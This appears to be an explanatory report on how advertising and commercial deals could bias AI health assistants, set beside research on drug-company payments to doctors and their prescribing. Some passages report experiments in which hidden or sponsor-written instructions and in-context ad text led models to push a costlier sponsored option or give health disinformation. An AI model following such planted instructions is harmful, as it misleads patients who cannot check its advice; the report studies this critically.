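# Commercial influence on health advice from AI assistants, and what the evidence on drug marketing to doctors suggests

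## What a conflict of interest in medical advice is

A conflict of interest in medical advice exists when something other than the patient's good, most often money, could have influenced the advice. Patients usually cannot check the advice they get, so they trust that the doctor chose a drug for their sake. For decades, drug companies have paid doctors, sent sales representatives to them and, where the law allows, advertised to their patients, and researchers have measured how this affects prescribing. The same concern now applies to AI assistants, conversational products such as ChatGPT that run on a large language model and answer many of the questions people used to save for a doctor. Some of the companies behind them sell advertising, and Schwartz reported in *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (2026) that Google has begun to allow ads for certain pharmaceutical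 products on its AI-written search answers.

More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company's July announcement of a feature that connects medical records to the assistant. The number had stood at 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Health also takes up a good part of what people do with the product. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put it at over 5% of all messages worldwide, while Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which draws on a panel of Americans who volunteered their ChatGPT histories, found that about one conversation in ten is mainly about health. (The two shares measure different things, messages in one case and whole conversations in the other.)

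For drug marketing, what people ask chatbots matters as much as how many ask. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. They found that 34% used chatbots for at least one health reason, 22% for information about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Some people in that last group may act on an answer that no doctor has seen.

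### Primary and secondary interests

The usual account of conflicts of interest in medicine goes back to the political philosopher Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). Thompson distinguished two kinds of interest. The primary interest follows from the professional's duty, so for a doctor treating a patient it is the patient's health. A secondary interest is something else the professional might want, such as income, promotion, recognition or a favour for a friend.

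In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, built on this work in a report. The report's chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which became the standard reference, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence what a professional decides or does about a primary one. Influence is undue when the secondary interest carries inappropriate weight and distorts the pursuit of the primary one. The committee set no numerical threshold for undue influence and thought none possible, since the answer depends on the setting.

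Most secondary interests are respectable, such as a doctor's need to earn a living or a researcher's wish for recognition. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate than ambition or friendship, though the committee did not think it more corrupting.

The definition describes a situation without judging anyone's character, and a conflict exists whether or not it ever sways a decision. Doctors sometimes take offence at this and reply that they would never let a gift affect their judgement, or that critics should look at their actual decisions. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and that a serious attempt would require an intrusive inquiry into many small judgements. It also answered that decisions are hard to assess, because patients lack the knowledge and experts may not review them until the harm is done. Many clinical choices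 are close calls with a good case for several options, so patients must rely on the doctor's good faith. Rules about circumstances protect this trust as well as the decisions themselves.

Conflicts also vary in severity. The likelihood of undue influence depends on how much the secondary interest is worth relative to a typical income in the profession, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the professional has. The seriousness of the possible harm depends on which primary interest is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and how accountable the professional is for it.

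### Error, fraud and other kinds of bias

Plenty of bad advice has nothing to do with money. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, describes two people who described the same medical scenario to an assistant in slightly different words. One said it was the worst headache they had ever had, and the assistant sent them to the emergency room. It told the other to take aspirin and stay at home, although the condition was life-threatening. Nothing suggests that anyone stood to gain from the mistake. A better model might have avoided it, but improving a model does not remove conflicts of interest. An assistant that knew everything about headaches could still favour a sponsor's painkiller.

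A conflict of interest, unlike fraud, does not require intent. A doctor who agrees to write prescriptions for money has taken a kickback. In the committee's view, once a gift or shareholding has actually distorted someone's judgement, the problem is no longer mainly a conflict of interest but a different offence, such as malpractice, scientific misconduct or a kickback, and calls for different procedures. Much influence falls short of such offences. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest*, writing about researchers with financial stakes in their own results, warns that unintentional bias can be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct, because biased people do not know that their behaviour has changed.

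Bias can also arise without a commercial source. A doctor may favour a drug because a respected teacher used it, and a language model may name a famous brand more often than its rivals because the brand appeared more often in its training text. Either habit can harm a patient. Some hard choices involve no secondary interest at all. A doctor whose patient has a contagious disease owes that patient confidentiality and owes other people protection. The committee called this a conflict of obligation, because both duties have a fair claim to come first.

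### How drug companies reach doctors and patients

An industry payment is anything of value that a drug or device company gives a doctor. Payments range from pens and sandwiches to speaking fees, consulting contracts, seats on scientific advisory boards and shares in the company. Some payments are for real work, and the committee said that ties between doctors and industry have important benefits, particularly in developing new tests and treatments. In the United States, companies report their payments to Open Payments, a public database created by the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, so researchers can compare what doctors received with what they prescribed.

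Detailing is the drug industry's term for sales visits to doctors. A company's representative presents its products, answers questions, and often leaves free samples or brings lunch for the staff. Because visits and payments tend to come together, their effects are hard to separate. A visit can provide useful information, and a busy doctor may first hear of a new drug this way, but the information comes from someone whose job is to sell the product.

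Direct-to-consumer advertising promotes prescription drugs to the public through television commercials, magazine pages and search ads. Because patients still need a prescription, the ads have to work by sending them to their doctors with the name of a drug in mind. Most countries forbid such advertising. In line with these bans, Google lets advertisers use prescription drug terms for promotion only in campaigns aimed at the United States, Canada and New Zealand, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates Medicines Policy Regarding Prescription Drug Terms*.

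### The parts of an assistant

An assistant is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. Developers train the model by adjusting the numbers inside the function, first until it predicts a huge collection of writing well, and then further using examples and ratings of good answers. OpenAI also trains its models specifically for health conversations, and checks the results using realistic scenarios and marking schemes that it develops with hundreds of physicians. The model is separate from the product, which can use more than one. In July 2026, ChatGPT ran on one model for free accounts and offered paying users a stronger one.

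An AI model writes its answer using only what it learned in training and the text it receives, called the context. The context includes the user's question and a system prompt from the operator, the company that deploys the assistant. (The operator may have built the model itself or may rent it from another company.) The system prompt gives standing instructions about role, tone and limits, and users normally do not see it. Many assistants also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a private library and adds the passages it finds to the context. The context can also include personal data. For example, ChatGPT users in the United States can now let it draw on their medical records and on readings from their phones and watches.

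The interface is what appears on the screen: the answer, any links, and perhaps a labelled ad, which the operator marks as paid and shows apart from the answer. Such an ad need not enter the context, because ordinary software can add it to the page after the model has finished. The interface also affects how easily users can compare sources. Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Advertising and large language models* that a traditional search engine gives people a set of sources to weigh against each other, while an assistant compresses them into a single narrative.

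### Three cases

A doctor who accepts lunch from a sales representative has a conflict of interest on the committee's definition, even if the doctor goes on prescribing well. The conflict is mild if there is a single lunch and more serious if the lunches are weekly. Good prescribing may not show that the lunch had no effect. Patients often have several clinically acceptable options, so a doctor could drift towards the representative's drug without ever prescribing badly. The committee's line between conflicts and offences looks too neat here. The doctor has made no bargain, so there is no kickback, and has given sound care, so there is hardly malpractice. Yet the company has gained sales, and the patient or an insurer may have paid more for a drug no better than its rivals.

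A salaried doctor who owns shares in a clinic can have a conflict of interest without any payment or visit from a drug company. The doctor's salary doesn't depend on what they prescribe, but each patient they refer to the clinic for scans helps a business they partly own. The severity of the conflict depends on the size of the holding, how free the doctor is to refer patients elsewhere and whether anyone independent reviews the referrals. The conflict almost disappears if the doctor's decisions don't affect the clinic's business. An operator that sells advertising is in some ways more like this doctor than the one who took the lunch, because its interest is permanent, comes from its own business and doesn't depend on outside pressure.

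In the last case, an assistant's operator sells ads, but the model never receives them. The model has no income, so any secondary interest belongs to the operator, which earns the revenue and also decides on the training, system prompt, sources and interface. Keeping ads out of the model's context removes the most direct way for an advertiser to influence an answer and makes undue influence less likely, but the conflict remains. The operator could still train the assistant to prolong conversations so that people see more ads, or steer it away from answers that would upset a large advertiser. The committee's questions about harm are also important here, because one operator's choices can reach hundreds of millions of people and no medical licensing board oversees those choices.

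ChatGPT comes close to this case, though how close is uncertain. Crossman and colleagues report that OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, and that the company says the ads are clearly labelled, appear apart from the main answer and do not influence it. It is unclear from their summary whether the text of an ad ever enters the model's context. OpenAI has also promised not to use connected medical records, or conversations that draw on them, to target ads.

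Whether a technology company can have a conflict of interest in the medical sense is a serious legal question, but it matters less for judging the risk to users. The company is not a medical professional, and the idea grew out of the law on fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit. It is far from clear that a company operating an AI assistant owes its users any such duty. But a company that trains its models for health conversations and invites people to connect their medical records has made its users' health part of the product's purpose, and those users are no better able to check an answer than a patient is to check a prescription.

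### The argument

The case for treating commercial influence on assistants as a medical problem rests on four premises:

1. Payments and promotion from drug companies change what doctors prescribe.
2. The causes of that change have counterparts in AI assistants.
3. Assistants' recommendations shift when a commercial interest is present.
4. The shift is hard to see, so disclosure, which means telling people about the interest, is not enough protection on its own.

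One of these premises can be false while another is true. A model might favour an advertised drug simply because the ad was in its context, without anything like the gratitude a doctor may feel when a drug company buys lunch. The third premise would then be true but the second largely false, and safeguards designed for doctors might not work. Even if the first premise is beyond dispute, it may be weak evidence about software. The following sections test the premises, starting with how money can influence an assistant's answer.

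## How money can reach an assistant's health answer

Money can influence an assistant at several points, from paid content below an answer to the training of the model that writes it. The table lists six channels, ordered roughly by how directly payment affects the advice. Links are the hardest to rank because they can determine where a patient spends money without changing the wording of the advice.

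| Channel | Who pays | What the payment changes | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ad outside the context | An advertiser, per view or per click | The page around the answer | The ad, its label and its position |
| Ad text in the context | An advertiser or a seller offering commission | The text the model works from | The answer, and sometimes the ad |
| Operator instructions | A partner company | The system prompt | Patterns across many answers |
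| Paid or preferred sources | A publisher, seller or partner | Which passages reach the model | The citations, but not the sources passed over |
| Affiliate, booking and pharmacy links | The business that gains a customer | What the user can easily do next | Buttons and destinations, but often not the commission |
| Training that rewards revenue | Nobody directly; the operator earns more | The model itself | Very little without the developer's help |

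An outsider who notices that an assistant favours one brand usually cannot tell why, or whether anyone paid for it. Frequent mentions in the training text, a high search ranking and a sponsor's fee could all produce the same answer. Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026) conclude in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* that no outside audit can trace such a pattern to one cause. Researchers therefore rely heavily on what companies publish about their own products. Those documents are good evidence of what a company has promised but weaker evidence of what its assistant tells users.

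### Ads beside the answer

ChatGPT's ads are the main example of labelled ads outside the model's context. According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*, a buyer sets the most it will pay per thousand views or per click, and OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5 a click. OpenAI then runs a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly the minimum needed to beat the runner-up. Bids are weighted by relevance, so a more relevant ad can beat a higher bid.

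An ad system needs access to the conversation to judge which ads are relevant. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the ad auction. OpenAI says that the ad system passes no information back to the conversation. Its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, states that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses, and that ChatGPT by default has no access to the ads on the user's screen.

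The one exception is when a user chooses "Ask ChatGPT" from an ad's menu, which passes the ad to the model so that it can answer questions about it. OpenAI states that advertisers do not influence what ChatGPT says about a shared ad. Advertisers may well have no control over the system, but the ad's wording is now part of the text the model works from, and it can still affect the answer.

In an August 2026 audit, Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts to see which ads different users were shown. They found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads and that consumer goods dominated the ads, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Outsiders can use this kind of audit to see which ads appear, but not what text the model received.

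A paired test would come closer to showing whether ads affect the answers. OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn ads off in exchange for lower usage limits, and says this does not change the answers. Anyone could ask both versions the same health questions many times and compare the responses. A consistent difference would cast doubt on OpenAI's claim, while finding none would be reassuring only about the questions asked.

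### Ads inside the context

Ad text can also reach a model through the tools it uses. Many assistants can call outside services to do things like search a shop or compare prices, using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The service sends back text, and software adds it to the model's context, including any ads it contains. The user learns about the ad and the payment behind it only if the model's answer or the assistant's interface mentions them.

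*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is. In November the researchers contacted 101,363 openly accessible services and found evidence of advertising on 0.57% of them. Their queries returned 6,499 ads from 226 services, and only 9.3% of those ads carried an explicit sponsored label. Nearly two-thirds of the links hid their destination. When a question showed an intention to buy, the services tended to return different ads, but each service's level of disclosure stayed the same.

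When the researchers could tell who had inserted an ad, it was nearly always the company running the service. Most of these ads were affiliate links, which pay a commission when somebody buys. The link may be attached to a result the service would have returned anyway. Sponsored items were much rarer, but they can change which results reach the model and in what order.

These findings are not specific to health, and the true share could be higher because the researchers could not query services that require a login. But they show a gap in the usual promises, since an operator can keep its own ads out of the context and still let in someone else's. Ad text in the context can also affect medical answers. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test in which models picked a given drug 35% of the time without an ad for it and 47.6% of the time with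 a labelled ad. A later section examines experiments of this kind.

### Instructions and preferred sources

An operator could also sell an instruction in the system prompt. A pharmacy chain, for example, might pay to have its own-brand painkiller recommended first, and the user would see only a helpful suggestion. Models often comply with such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which most of 23 models, after gentle encouragement, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In a study cited by Wójcik and colleagues, hidden instructions led general-purpose models to give health disinformation in 88 of 100 responses.

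It is unclear whether anyone sells such instructions to a consumer health assistant's sponsors. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the companies' official documents as of May and knew of no working product that disclosed an open auction for space inside the generated text. Academics have designed such auctions on paper, including some that run fragment by fragment as the model writes and others in which ads compete for a passage of the answer. The lack of documented sales is somewhat reassuring, but a private deal between an operator and a partner would leave no public document.

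Payment can also affect which sources an assistant retrieves. An operator might accept a fee for including a drug company's pages, or rank a partner's library first. The model could then write an accurate summary of a one-sided set of passages. Readers can follow the citations, but they can't tell from them which sources the software passed over. Websites can also rewrite their pages to improve their chances of appearing in answers, without paying the operator. In one experiment outside medicine, cited by Wójcik and colleagues, this raised a source's visibility in generated answers by up to about 40%. A later section covers what drug companies write for models to find.

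### What an answer says and what it makes easy to do next

When money comes through affiliate, booking or pharmacy links, there may be nothing wrong with the advice itself. Wójcik and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of evidence of commercial influence. Content traces are in the text of the answer, such as which options are included, in what order, how warmly they are described and what is left out. Pathway traces are in what the user can easily do next, such as where a link leads, which pharmacy is the default and how many steps each option takes.

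Their example has two assistants that both tell a user it would be reasonable to discuss the symptoms with a clinician. One presents several comparable ways of getting care. The other puts a prominent booking button under the sentence, preselects a clinic in the operator's own group and carries the conversation into the booking form. To find any other clinic, the user has to start a separate search. A medical reviewer who read only the text would give both assistants the same mark, though one of them is sending its operator patients. (The authors' affiliations include LUX MED, a private healthcare company in Warsaw, so their employer has its own stake in where assistants send people.)

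Integration can also help patients. A form that already contains their history may get them seen sooner, and the in-house clinic may be the nearest one or the one their insurer covers. Wójcik and colleagues would compare pathways only after accounting for eligibility, availability, cost, coverage and geography. They would treat any remaining advantage for the operator's own clinic as a reason to investigate, not as proof of intent. This approach seems right, but it would be hard for an outside auditor, who would rarely know what each user's insurance covers.

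One audit found that AI search gave clinically appropriate answers alongside links to illegal online pharmacies, although nothing in the audit suggested that the operator profited. The closest parallel in ordinary medicine is hospitals taking over doctors' practices. Research has associated these takeovers with changes in where patients go for further care and in the cost of that care.

A commission's influence also depends on its size and form. SemiAnalysis' *GPT-5 Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, floating the idea of a flat transaction fee on items that ChatGPT would show anyway. A flat fee would remove most of the reason to favor one shop over another, but OpenAI would still have a reason to favor a purchase over no purchase, and the best health advice is often to buy nothing and wait a week.

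Wójcik and colleagues found no study showing that deployed health assistants steer users towards options that earn the operator money, and they do not claim that any assistant does. Only five of their sources offered direct evidence about health answers or how people use them, and just two of those looked at commercial bias or repeated choice of a brand. One of the two found answers about GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, less commercially biased than ordinary search results, but it covered only 17 questions and a single family of models. The search for sources, carried out in July 2026, was not exhaustive. With so few studies, the lack of evidence of steering reflects how little research has been done more than how assistants behave.

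### Training that rewards revenue

Revenue can also shape a model without anyone paying for a particular answer, for example if an operator trains its assistant to prolong conversations. That assistant might end a reply about a mild cold with another question instead of telling the user to rest. Training that scored responses on clicks or purchases could bias answers in a similar way.

Training is also the hardest channel to inspect. Wójcik and colleagues judge that outsiders cannot distinguish its effects from other causes unless the developer cooperates. OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent and that it puts user trust ahead of revenue. Nobody has documented a health assistant trained to raise revenue, but the financial pressure is real. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites internal documents, obtained by the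 news site The Information, that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of the year.

### OpenAI's health advertising rules

OpenAI limited its ad test, which began on 9 February 2026, to the free plan and Go, its cheapest subscription. At the time it said that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, as IQVIA's *AI advertising is coming to healthcare* (2026) records. The company has loosened that position since. The changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* allows a fairly exact history:

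- In March, OpenAI published its first set of ad policies.
- In April, it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. Sensitive conversations stayed off limits.
- In May, it added an account of how it reviews ads. It also introduced a self-service system for buying them, as it announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026).
- In July, it spelled out which health products qualified and in which countries.
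- In August, its two revisions concerned housing, jobs and legal services, leaving health alone.
- In September, it clarified its right to decline ads, including ads that conflict with its own business interests.
- In November, it gave more detail on where ads may appear and who may buy them. The current version dates from 20 November.

In August, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI's February announcement still contained the original promise about regulated topics, even though the company had updated it three times.

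OpenAI's current rules bar ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and from conversations involving serious mental distress. A passing mention of illness does not necessarily exclude ads. On a plain reading, someone who asks which supplements help with sleep could see an ad, while someone who asks about their mother's cancer should not. OpenAI's automated systems have to classify the many health questions that fall between those two.

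Under a separate rule, OpenAI may approve health advertisers in the United States case by case in nine categories: disease awareness campaigns, minimally invasive cosmetic procedures, consumer medical devices and apps, dietary supplements, dental services, vision care, health insurance, hospitals and urgent care, and medical testing. Prescription drugs are not on the list. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* also bar prescription-only medicines from merchants' product listings in ChatGPT, which removes the most obvious way to buy a drug through ChatGPT.

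Drug companies in the United States have long run disease awareness campaigns, which describe a condition and urge people to see a doctor without naming a product. OpenAI forbids policy advocacy in these campaigns but does not expressly forbid drug companies from sponsoring them. If OpenAI approved such a sponsor, the company could reach people asking about a condition that its drug treats.

Health-related ads are already common in ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal reports that SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking, ran about 50,000 commercial prompts in July and found ads on 28.69% of those in its healthcare category. The rate for all categories was slightly lower, at 25.94%. The prompts were commercial and SE Ranking did not publish them, so the healthcare figure does not show that OpenAI broke its rules about personal health conversations.

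Hospitals have also started to buy ads in ChatGPT. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) describes a service that a health marketing company developed with OpenAI and announced in November. One of its first campaigns promotes cardiology at an academic medical centre. OpenAI decides which advertisers qualify, approves the ads and controls their delivery. The company says all of these are labelled ads outside the context.

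OpenAI's health feature has its own terms, including the promise not to use connected medical records for ad targeting. Wójcik and colleagues note that the feature lets people connect outside services for fitness, nutrition, weight management and grocery delivery. If these connections belong on the list at all, they belong to the link channel. They put commercial services next to health answers, but nothing public shows that OpenAI earns more when an answer sends someone to one.

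### Google and the other assistants

Google has gone further than OpenAI in allowing drug ads. According to IQVIA, it excluded healthcare when it announced ads for AI Mode, its conversational search, in May 2025. In October 2026 it began testing ads for pharmaceutical products, including prescription drugs, in AI Mode and in AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. The test is limited to the United States and uses standard text and shopping ads in sections marked "Sponsored". Google told Schwartz that its drug policies had not recently changed and that it had extended existing ad tests to these products. Schwartz looked for drug ads in both places and found none, so the test may be small.

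These ads are labelled, but it is less clear than with ChatGPT whether they stay outside the model's context. Qiu and Mei report that Google says ads can appear above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews. In its public statement about the drug test, Google does not say whether the model that writes the answer receives the ads.

Some recent designs also make ads harder to distinguish from unpaid content. *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a September test of ads that look like normal AI Mode text under a "Sponsored" label. The following month, Google tested mixing paid and unpaid products under a line that can read both "Sponsored" and "All products". In *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* (2026), Schwartz, who covers search for a living, could not tell from screenshots whether the items under "All products"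 were ads, and an ordinary user comparing allergy tablets is unlikely to do better.

At the end of October, Google announced that it would show ads on follow-up questions in AI Mode in the United States and expand AI Mode ads to ten more countries (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). The ten include Canada and New Zealand, where Google already accepts prescription drug terms in ads, but it has not announced drug ads in AI Mode in either country.

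For most other companies, the fullest record is Qiu and Mei's review of official positions in May 2026. Microsoft places ads below the answer in its Copilot assistant and uses the whole conversation to select them. It introduces each ad with an "ad voice", text explaining how the ad relates to what the user asked. The ads are separate from the answer, like other labelled ads, but this introduction ties the sponsor's message to the conversation in what may seem to be the assistant's own words.

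Meta had disclosed no paid placement in its assistant's answers. According to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), it uses people's conversations with its AI to target ads on its social networks, except in the UK, the EU and South Korea, and says it excludes conversations about health. This practice falls outside the six channels because Meta earns the ad money on other products, and the ads need not affect the assistant's answers. It still gives Meta a reason to want longer and more revealing conversations.

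Perplexity, an AI search company, lets US users buy products directly in its assistant, which puts it in the link channel. The company says advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products.

Wójcik and colleagues describe a more deeply integrated corporate group, which combines primary care, online consultations, prescriptions for weight-loss drugs and its own pharmacy. The description fits Amazon, which owns the clinic chain One Medical and an online pharmacy. The group says its clinicians send prescriptions to whichever pharmacy the patient chooses. This is a safeguard, but its strength depends on how many extra steps it takes to use an outside pharmacy.

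Anthropic has made the broadest commitment. It says that Claude will remain free of ads, that advertisers will not influence its responses, and that users will not see sponsored links beside their conversations or product placements they did not ask for. If Anthropic keeps to this, it rules out labelled ads, paid instructions and sources that advertisers pay to have favoured. However, Qiu and Mei record it as a position on the Claude product. Other companies rent the same models to build their own assistants, and a pharmacy that did so would write its own system prompt.

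## Payments to doctors and what they prescribe

Most of the evidence on whether payments change prescribing comes from the United States, where the Open Payments records begin in August 2013. About 67% of US physicians received at least one payment between 2015 and 2017, and over 80% did in some specialties, including cancer medicine and urology, according to I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020). The sums are mostly small. *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) found a median of $138 per paid physician in data for 2013. The mean was $1,750 because a few doctors received very large sums.

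Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) conducted a systematic review, which collects every study that meets criteria fixed in advance. Their paper, *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?*, covered 36 studies containing 101 separate analyses. In 89 of the analyses, payments were associated with more prescribing of the company's drug, more use of brand-name drugs or higher costs. Every study found at least one of these associations, and the pattern held across all the specialties and types of drug that researchers had examined. The other 12 analyses showed no clear difference, and none showed the opposite, according to Mad in America's *Pharmaceutical Industry Payments Influence Physician Prescribing Decisions, Study Finds*.

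The tally is impressive, but it shows only the direction of each result, not the size of the effect. It also overstates how many independent tests there have been. Most of the studies, as NEJM Journal Watch noted, matched Open Payments with prescription records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, so many of them analysed the same doctors. All but one of the 36 came from the United States, according to JournalFeed. Mitchell and colleagues rated 21 of the studies at serious risk of bias and warned that studies with null results may have gone unpublished. They still thought a causal effect likely, because nine studies found evidence that payment came before the change in prescribing, and 25 found that larger or more frequent payments were associated with larger differences in prescribing.

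### One meal and four brand-name drugs

In the best-known single study, *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (2016), DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues checked whether doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting a brand-name drug prescribed it more often than doctors who had accepted none. They chose four drugs that compete with similar drugs in the same class. The sample was 279,669 physicians and the meals cost less than $20, according to The Hospitalist's *Do we need to study physician and industry relations?*.

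The table gives the odds ratios reported in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs*. The last column applies each ratio to an invented starting share of 4%.

| Drug | Compared with | Odds ratio after one meal (95% confidence interval) | What a 4% share would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin, for high cholesterol | Other statins | 1.18 (1.17–1.18) | 4.7% |
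| Nebivolol, for high blood pressure | Other beta-blockers | 1.70 (1.69–1.72) | 6.6% |
| Olmesartan, for high blood pressure | Other drugs of two related classes | 1.52 (1.51–1.53) | 6.0% |
| Desvenlafaxine, for depression | Other antidepressants of two common classes | 2.18 (2.13–2.23) | 8.3% |

An odds ratio is easy to misread because the increase in share it implies depends on the starting share. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If nebivolol makes up 4% of a doctor's beta-blocker prescriptions, its odds are 4 to 96, or about 0.042. Multiplying by 1.70 gives 0.071, which converts back to a share of 6.6% (0.071 divided by 1.071). A doctor with 500 patients on beta-blockers would then have 33 on nebivolol instead of 20. If the starting share were 40%, the same odds ratio would raise it to about 53%, an increase of a third rather than 70%.

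Doctors who accepted more meals, or meals costing over $20, prescribed the promoted drugs at still higher rates. DeJong and colleagues called their result an association and did not claim that the meals caused the higher prescribing. The confidence intervals are very narrow because the sample is huge, but a large sample does not show whether doctors accepted the meals before or after they came to favor the drugs.

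### Paying doctors who already prescribe the drug

Drug companies monitor what doctors prescribe and aim their marketing at those who prescribe a lot. If representatives bring lunch mainly to doctors who already favour a drug, those doctors will prescribe more of it than others even if the lunch has no effect. This problem, called reverse causation, is the main objection to research linking payments to prescribing. It could also explain why doctors who receive more payments prescribe more, since a company may visit its best customers most often.

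The objection is partly right. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, found that before doctors received their first recorded payment for a drug, they already prescribed about 9% more of it, measured by spending, than doctors who never received one. Any study that compares paid and unpaid doctors at a single point in time will therefore include this earlier difference in its estimate of the payments' effect.

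Some doctors may also be more open to industry in general, seeing more representatives and trying more new products. *Bias amplification in the g-computation algorithm for time-varying treatments*, a study of 250,944 physicians, gives an idea of how much this matters. Doctors who received opioid-related payments only in 2017 had a 7.4% higher opioid prescribing rate the following year than doctors who received none in 2016 or 2017. The gap fell to 3.6% once the researchers accounted for payments for other drugs. For doctors with opioid payments in both years, the gap fell only from 16.0% to 13.5%.

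That study measured payments before prescribing, as a causal claim requires, but this order alone is weak evidence that the payments affected prescribing. A doctor who received a payment in 2017 and prescribed heavily in 2018 may have prescribed just as heavily in 2015. Tracking the same doctor's prescribing over time is a stronger test.

### The same doctor before and after a payment

Carey and colleagues used Medicare prescriptions from 2013 to 2015 to compare what each doctor prescribed before and after the first payment related to a drug, covering 574 drugs. A doctor's long-standing preference for a drug doesn't affect this comparison because it is present both before and after the payment. They used doctors who received no payment for the drug as a comparison group to remove the effect of changes that reached all doctors, such as a national advertising campaign.

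Prescribing could still rise after a payment without the payment causing it, if the company chose doctors whose prescribing of the drug was already rising. Carey and colleagues checked the twelve months before the payment and found that prescribing by paid and unpaid doctors followed parallel trends, which diverged in the month of the payment.

The effect was small and did not last. Over the following year, the number of patients on the drug was about 1.8% higher and spending on it 7.6% higher. Scaled up from the 20% sample of patients in the data, that is roughly one more Medicare patient for every eight paid doctors at any given time. The number of patients returned to its earlier level after about nine months. Restricting the analysis to payments of $20 or less hardly changed the results, so the effect does not depend on large fees. (Why so small a gift should work at all is a matter for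 a later section.)

An effect of this size is still worth the money to a drug company. Carey and colleagues estimated that a company spent about $596 over a year on visits to a doctor and meals, and gained about $3,051 in additional sales, though they called the calculation speculative.

The estimate covers the sales pitch as well as the lunch. Doctors averaged 2.8 payments in the year, so it also reflects a short series of contacts rather than a single meal. A doctor might also invite the representative in just after becoming curious about a drug, and parallel trends before the payments would not reveal that.

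*Pharma reps have visited doctors for decades* (Lupkin, 2024) describes a study by economists that found a similar figure for cancer drugs. Doctors prescribed about 5% more of these drugs after a representative's visit.

Other studies have found much larger effects. Grennan and colleagues, whose work Carey and colleagues discuss, compared hospitals that did and did not ban sales representatives and estimated that meals raised cardiologists' prescribing of a promoted statin by about 70%. Part of the gap is probably because comparing hospitals captures the effect of a doctor's whole relationship with a company, built up over years, while a before-and-after comparison captures only what changes after a recorded payment. If a doctor had been having lunch with representatives for a decade before 2013, the before-and-after comparison would miss most of the effect of those lunches.

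### Colleagues who received nothing

Another way to avoid reverse causation is to study doctors whom the company did not pay. Agha and Zeltzer (2019), in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, did this for Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto, three blood thinners that were new at the time. Between 2014 and 2016, companies promoted them with about 1.8 million small transfers, mostly meals with a median value of $13, and nearly 30,000 speaking and consulting fees averaging over $2,200. Fewer than 1% of doctors received these fees. Most were heart specialists, and they tended to share patients with many other doctors.

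Agha and Zeltzer estimated that each additional quarter in which a doctor received a meal raised the doctor's own prescribing of the promoted drug by about 5%, and each additional quarter with a fee raised it by about 6%. Doctors who received fees already prescribed over five times as much of the drug as those who received meals, so their increase involved many more patients.

When a doctor received a fee, each colleague who shared patients with that doctor also prescribed about 1.8% more. The company had not chosen these colleagues, so the rise is harder to explain as a reward for doctors who already favored its drug. The rise was larger when the two doctors shared more patients. Paid doctors had about 62 such colleagues on average, so small effects on each one add up. Agha and Zeltzer roughly estimate that $3,000 in fees brought in $1,600 in additional sales from the paid doctor and $5,300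 from the colleagues.

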